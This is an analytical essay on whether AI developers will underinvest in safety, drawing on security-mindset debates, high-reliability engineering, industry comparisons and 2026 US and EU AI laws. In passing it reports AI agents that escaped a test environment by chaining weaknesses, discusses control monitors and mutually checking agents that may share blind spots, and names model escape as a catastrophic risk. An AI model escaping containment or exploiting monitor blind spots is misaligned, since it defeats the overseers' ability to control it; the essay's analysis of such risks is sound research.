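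Finally, AI can do much of the work quickly. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers used one of its models to find and repair weaknesses in the company's systems. Coral replies that any method that speeds up careful work can speed up careless work even more. If AI cuts a careful project from 30 months to three and a careless one from 20 months to two, the careful project still takes 50% longer. But the delay falls from ten months to one, so a company with a lead of a few months could take the extra care and stay ahead. If AI also speeds up its rivals, though, its lead may shrink in the same proportion as the delay. People also have to check the AI's work, especially when a model is testing the safety of a similar model.

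### Reasons to expect less

The worst AI failures may come without smaller ones first. Software engineers saw many examples of the browser flaw that elspood kept reporting before they generally understood how to prevent it. With AI, elspood warns, "There will be no fire alarm." The events of 2026 are partly reassuring, because OpenAI's agents escaped while still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the company moved many engineers to security as a result. But some dangers may appear only in much more capable systems. The essay on high-reliability engineering compares this to a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing one at a tenth of the power, then two tenths, would not make the full explosion safe. Companies shift the most effort after a visible failure, so they are likely to do the least about dangers that give no warning.

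Some of the necessary methods are also unknown, which is why Ladish was less hopeful about alignment than about protecting model weights. In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described how slow research on such problems can be. About ten years earlier, researchers had found that they could change a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice, and a program that had recognised the cat would label it guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this kind of attack but made little progress. The best defences improved until about 2020 and then hardly at all.

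A company may spend more when its methods are less effective. In the earlier example, making security spending a tenth as productive roughly doubled the best amount to spend, because the company had to pay more for each reduction in risk. If spending were a hundredth as productive, the first dollar would prevent 50 cents of loss, and the company should spend nothing. A developer may therefore spend a lot on methods that work moderately well and almost nothing on research that will probably fail, even if that research is the only way to prevent the worst outcomes.

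AI safety work is also harder to verify than a security patch. Carlini showed this with an image-recognition defence that researchers had presented at a leading security conference. The program was right 92% of the time on ordinary images, and the researchers' own attack seemed to make it more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. He said he could test any defence of this kind in two days, but that nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. METR's doubts in October 2026 about Anthropic's methods suggest that verification is still a problem. A company that cannot show whether its safety work succeeded will find it hard to sell that work to customers or justify funding it.

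The causes of neglect therefore seem weaker for work on a model's everyday behaviour than for security, and stronger for work on rare catastrophes. A developer could spend heavily on safety overall but little on reducing the risk of catastrophe.

### The security mindset

Yudkowsky also claims in his dialogues that the right kind of thinking is scarcer than hours of work. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the character Coral distinguishes the skill of "ordinary paranoia", which is imagining attacks and blocking them, from that of a "security mindset" (a term Coral takes from Bruce Schneier). Someone with a security mindset also doubts their own assumptions and tries to build a system that relies on as few of them as possible.

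Coral's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts the file in case an intruder reads it. But the computer has to keep the key somewhere to check passwords, and the intruder may find that too. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little protection, because whatever lets an intruder read two of them will probably reveal the rest. A programmer with a security mindset stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares it with the stored hash. The programmer still protects the file, but an intruder who reads it cannot use the hashes to log in.

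Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dangerously fast overnight while nobody was watching, he replied that the developer should not have to guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a person approves more. By this standard, Anthropic's check, which screens its agents' actions in advance, is better designed than OpenAI's rule of giving staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert. OpenAI's rule assumes that little irreversible harm will happen in half an hour.

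Coral says that a project to build a new kind of secure system needs several experts with a lot of authority, including a cofounder. An outside adviser would have to argue for every precaution and would soon run out of influence. Executives who lack the security mindset also cannot tell who has it. For example, many websites require passwords to include capital letters and digits, which leads to passwords such as "Password1!". The rule impresses customers and investors, who do not know that a few random words would be safer and easier to remember.

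If this is right, adding hours to a badly led project will achieve little. Coral describes a project whose odds of failure are 1,000,000 to 1. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, but they would still be 200,000 to 1. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. A company's safety budget would then be a poor guide to its safety unless one also knew who was in charge of spending it.

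Engineering time still matters in the dialogue, where Coral expects a secure version of a new system to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer if that is less. A project that would take two years if done carelessly would take at least three. Coral calls this estimate a very optimistic minimum, and Yudkowsky gives no data for it.

Critics in the comments objected that Yudkowsky treats the mindset as something people are born with, and one of his defenders agreed that he had given little evidence that it is often impossible to teach. Another commenter described a maker of medical equipment that learned security over several years. The company put one of its development managers in charge, paid for training and conferences, and let him hire consultants, and he became good enough to judge their work and recruit real experts. At another large company, the commenter said,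 security staff left because they had too little influence. These anecdotes suggest that companies can acquire the skill but may waste it if they do not give the experts authority.

The critics also disputed Coral's claim that engineers must build every exposed part of a system robustly. They cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments. Its security depends mainly on the small layer of software that keeps those compartments apart. If AI developers could find a similar way to make the problem smaller, safety would take much less effort than Coral expects. The defender replied that MIRI's researchers already looked for such shortcuts.

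In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between AI safety and security. He argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. The process that trains a model does not adapt to defeat the developers, so a method that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing so. Pope considers such a method close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned model would itself be an adversary, but he thinks developers should concentrate on not creating such a model.

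Coral had partly anticipated this objection by arguing that the real danger comes from any process that searches for unusual outcomes, even one that is not an enemy. A one-kilobyte input can take about 10²⁴⁰⁰ forms. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause a fault, a computer receiving a billion random inputs a second will practically never encounter one, but an intelligent search may find one quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved more like an intelligent search when they combined several weaknesses to break out of a test environment.

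Pope's distinction still seems right for the training process. But training that produces good values 99% of the time may not be enough if a single failure can be catastrophic. A developer that trained 20 powerful models would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one with bad values, assuming the failures were independent. Pope's more important point for predicting investment is that alignment may be easier than pessimists believe. If so, modest spending could be enough, and the record of security would be a poor guide to how much spending the risk warrants.

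### Engineering without a full specification

Some people think AI developers should copy the practices of engineering fields where systems must work the first time. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. He wanted AI researchers to write hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each application and how much error was acceptable.

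The essay on high-reliability engineering, partly a reply to him, is by a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before moving to AI safety. The firm's engineers first defined exactly what a device should do and under which conditions. They built a model that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Then they tested the parts under vibration, vacuum, heat and radiation, and compared the measurements with the predictions to find anything they had missed. Using these methods, the firm built a component for NASA's Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time it flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

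The physicist doubts that anyone can start this way with an AI that could found and run a company. In 1994 nobody could have specified what Jeff Bezos should do at Amazon, which later built a cloud computing business, a kind of business that did not yet exist. A developer could instead list what the AI must not do, but a capable system might find loopholes in any list. If it reliably followed the spirit of the rules, a long list would be unnecessary. The physicist still thinks developers need the same depth of understanding before they release such a system. They would probably have to specify its motives instead of its actions, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

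Commenters on the essay were more hopeful about partial solutions. One recommended Nancy Leveson's methods, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. If lightning must never strike a device, for instance, engineers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state the system must prevent. Another suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The physicist replied that a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

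A third commenter proposed building a reliable system from unreliable models that check each other. If 0.1% of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform were misaligned, that would be about 30 agents at any time. Suppose three other agents have to approve every risky action, and each misses one harmful action in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in a billion gets past all three. But copies of the same model may all miss the same harmful actions.

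A commenter with long experience of large cloud systems said that each improvement in reliability beyond about 99.9% requires far more money than the last, and far greater sacrifices in features and speed of change. Companies will probably fund ordinary safety work on current models, because it resembles what they already do to make products reliable. The same commenter doubted that competition would let them slow down enough to do the rest of the safety work.

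### Software, aviation or nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power might seem better comparisons than software, because their failures can kill many people and their engineers put safety first. The table below compares some conditions that affect investment.

| | Software | Aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before use | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Informal in the United States |
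| People most at risk | Customers and outsiders | Passengers and crew | Workers and people nearby | Possibly everyone |
| Clear specification | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Time between major changes | Days to months | Years | Often decades | Months |
| Deliberate attacks | Constant | Occasional | Occasional | Constant, and sometimes by the model itself |

Frontier AI is much closer to software than to aviation or nuclear power in its incentives and pace. Airlines and reactor operators invest heavily in safety partly because a regulator can ground an aircraft or shut down a plant. Their record shows what companies do under strict rules, so it can't be used to predict what AI developers would do without such rules. It is more useful for judging how much investment the risk warrants, because a serious AI failure could do far more harm than a typical data breach.

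CISA compares its campaign for secure software, which began in 2023, with the movement that followed Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Nader exposed dangers that manufacturers had built into their cars, and the movement pushed them to make safety a priority, more than 60 years after companies began selling cars. This history supports the view that safety investment depends heavily on outside pressure. However, car makers could learn from frequent accidents that each killed a few people, and AI developers may not have that opportunity.

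### What AI law would change

Laws can act on each of the causes in the argument. Most of the relevant laws already passed in the United States make safety work more visible. Those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, published safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. New York generally allows only 72 hours for a report, and Illinois also requires independent audits.

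New York's law also covers work that customers cannot see. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how they protect model weights and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This should make it harder to neglect such work unnoticed, though how much harder will depend on whether officials can check what companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that how California carries out its own law could also affect AI governance elsewhere.

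The fines are too small to change much by themselves. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue was about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A proposed amendment would apply the same limits to each day of a violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could then cost $90 million, or about one day's revenue. The amendment would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which may worry executives more than the fine.

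Liability would address harm to outsiders more directly. California's legislature removed liability provisions from its frontier AI law after industry lobbying, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. But according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a separate California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove the rest of their case. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would go further and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

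Because companies are under pressure to release products quickly, safety rules need to bind every competitor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. If every developer has to pass a test before selling a model, each has a reason to do safety work early and does not lose customers to a rival that skips the test. But most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and developers could release many new models in that time.

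Anthropic has shared a draft AI safety bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require safety plans, tests and regular outside reviews. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model might soon cause a disaster that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. By asking for binding rules, Anthropic gives some support to the view that companies cannot do enough alone. But the bill would override some state laws, so Anthropic may partly be trying to avoid stricter or conflicting ones.

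None of these federal bills has passed. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In the meantime, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

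The European Union's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A month later, officials asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). These requests will create work for lawyers, but it is too early to tell whether they will also lead companies to assign more engineers to safety.

### What would raise or lower confidence

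The best evidence against the argument would be expensive safety work that neither customers nor the law requires. For example, developers could let outsiders test their monitors by planting harmful actions, then publish the share that the monitors miss. If several companies did this and kept paying to improve the results through a year without a serious incident, they would be behaving quite differently from most software companies.

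A simpler test is whether the engineers whom OpenAI and Anthropic moved to security and safety in 2026 stay there. The argument that security practice predicts investment in AI safety will look stronger if, by the end of 2027, most of them are back on other work, nobody has replaced them, and known weaknesses remain. It will look weaker if the companies keep them there while a rival catches up.

Developers could also record how long they take to fix known weaknesses in their safeguards, much as companies record patching times. Long delays in making easy fixes would strongly support the argument, because people criticise the same behaviour in security, but slow progress on an unsolved research problem would not support it.

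New laws that make developers liable for harm to outsiders will help to test the explanation. If developers then do much more safety work, the lack of liability was probably holding them back. If they change little, they may already have been doing enough, or they may not expect anyone to win a case against them.

Another escape or attack would not by itself show that a developer invests too little in safety, because even one that invests heavily can fail at a hard problem. Investigators would need to find out whether the company had known about the weakness, how much work a repair would have taken, and what its engineers were working on instead.
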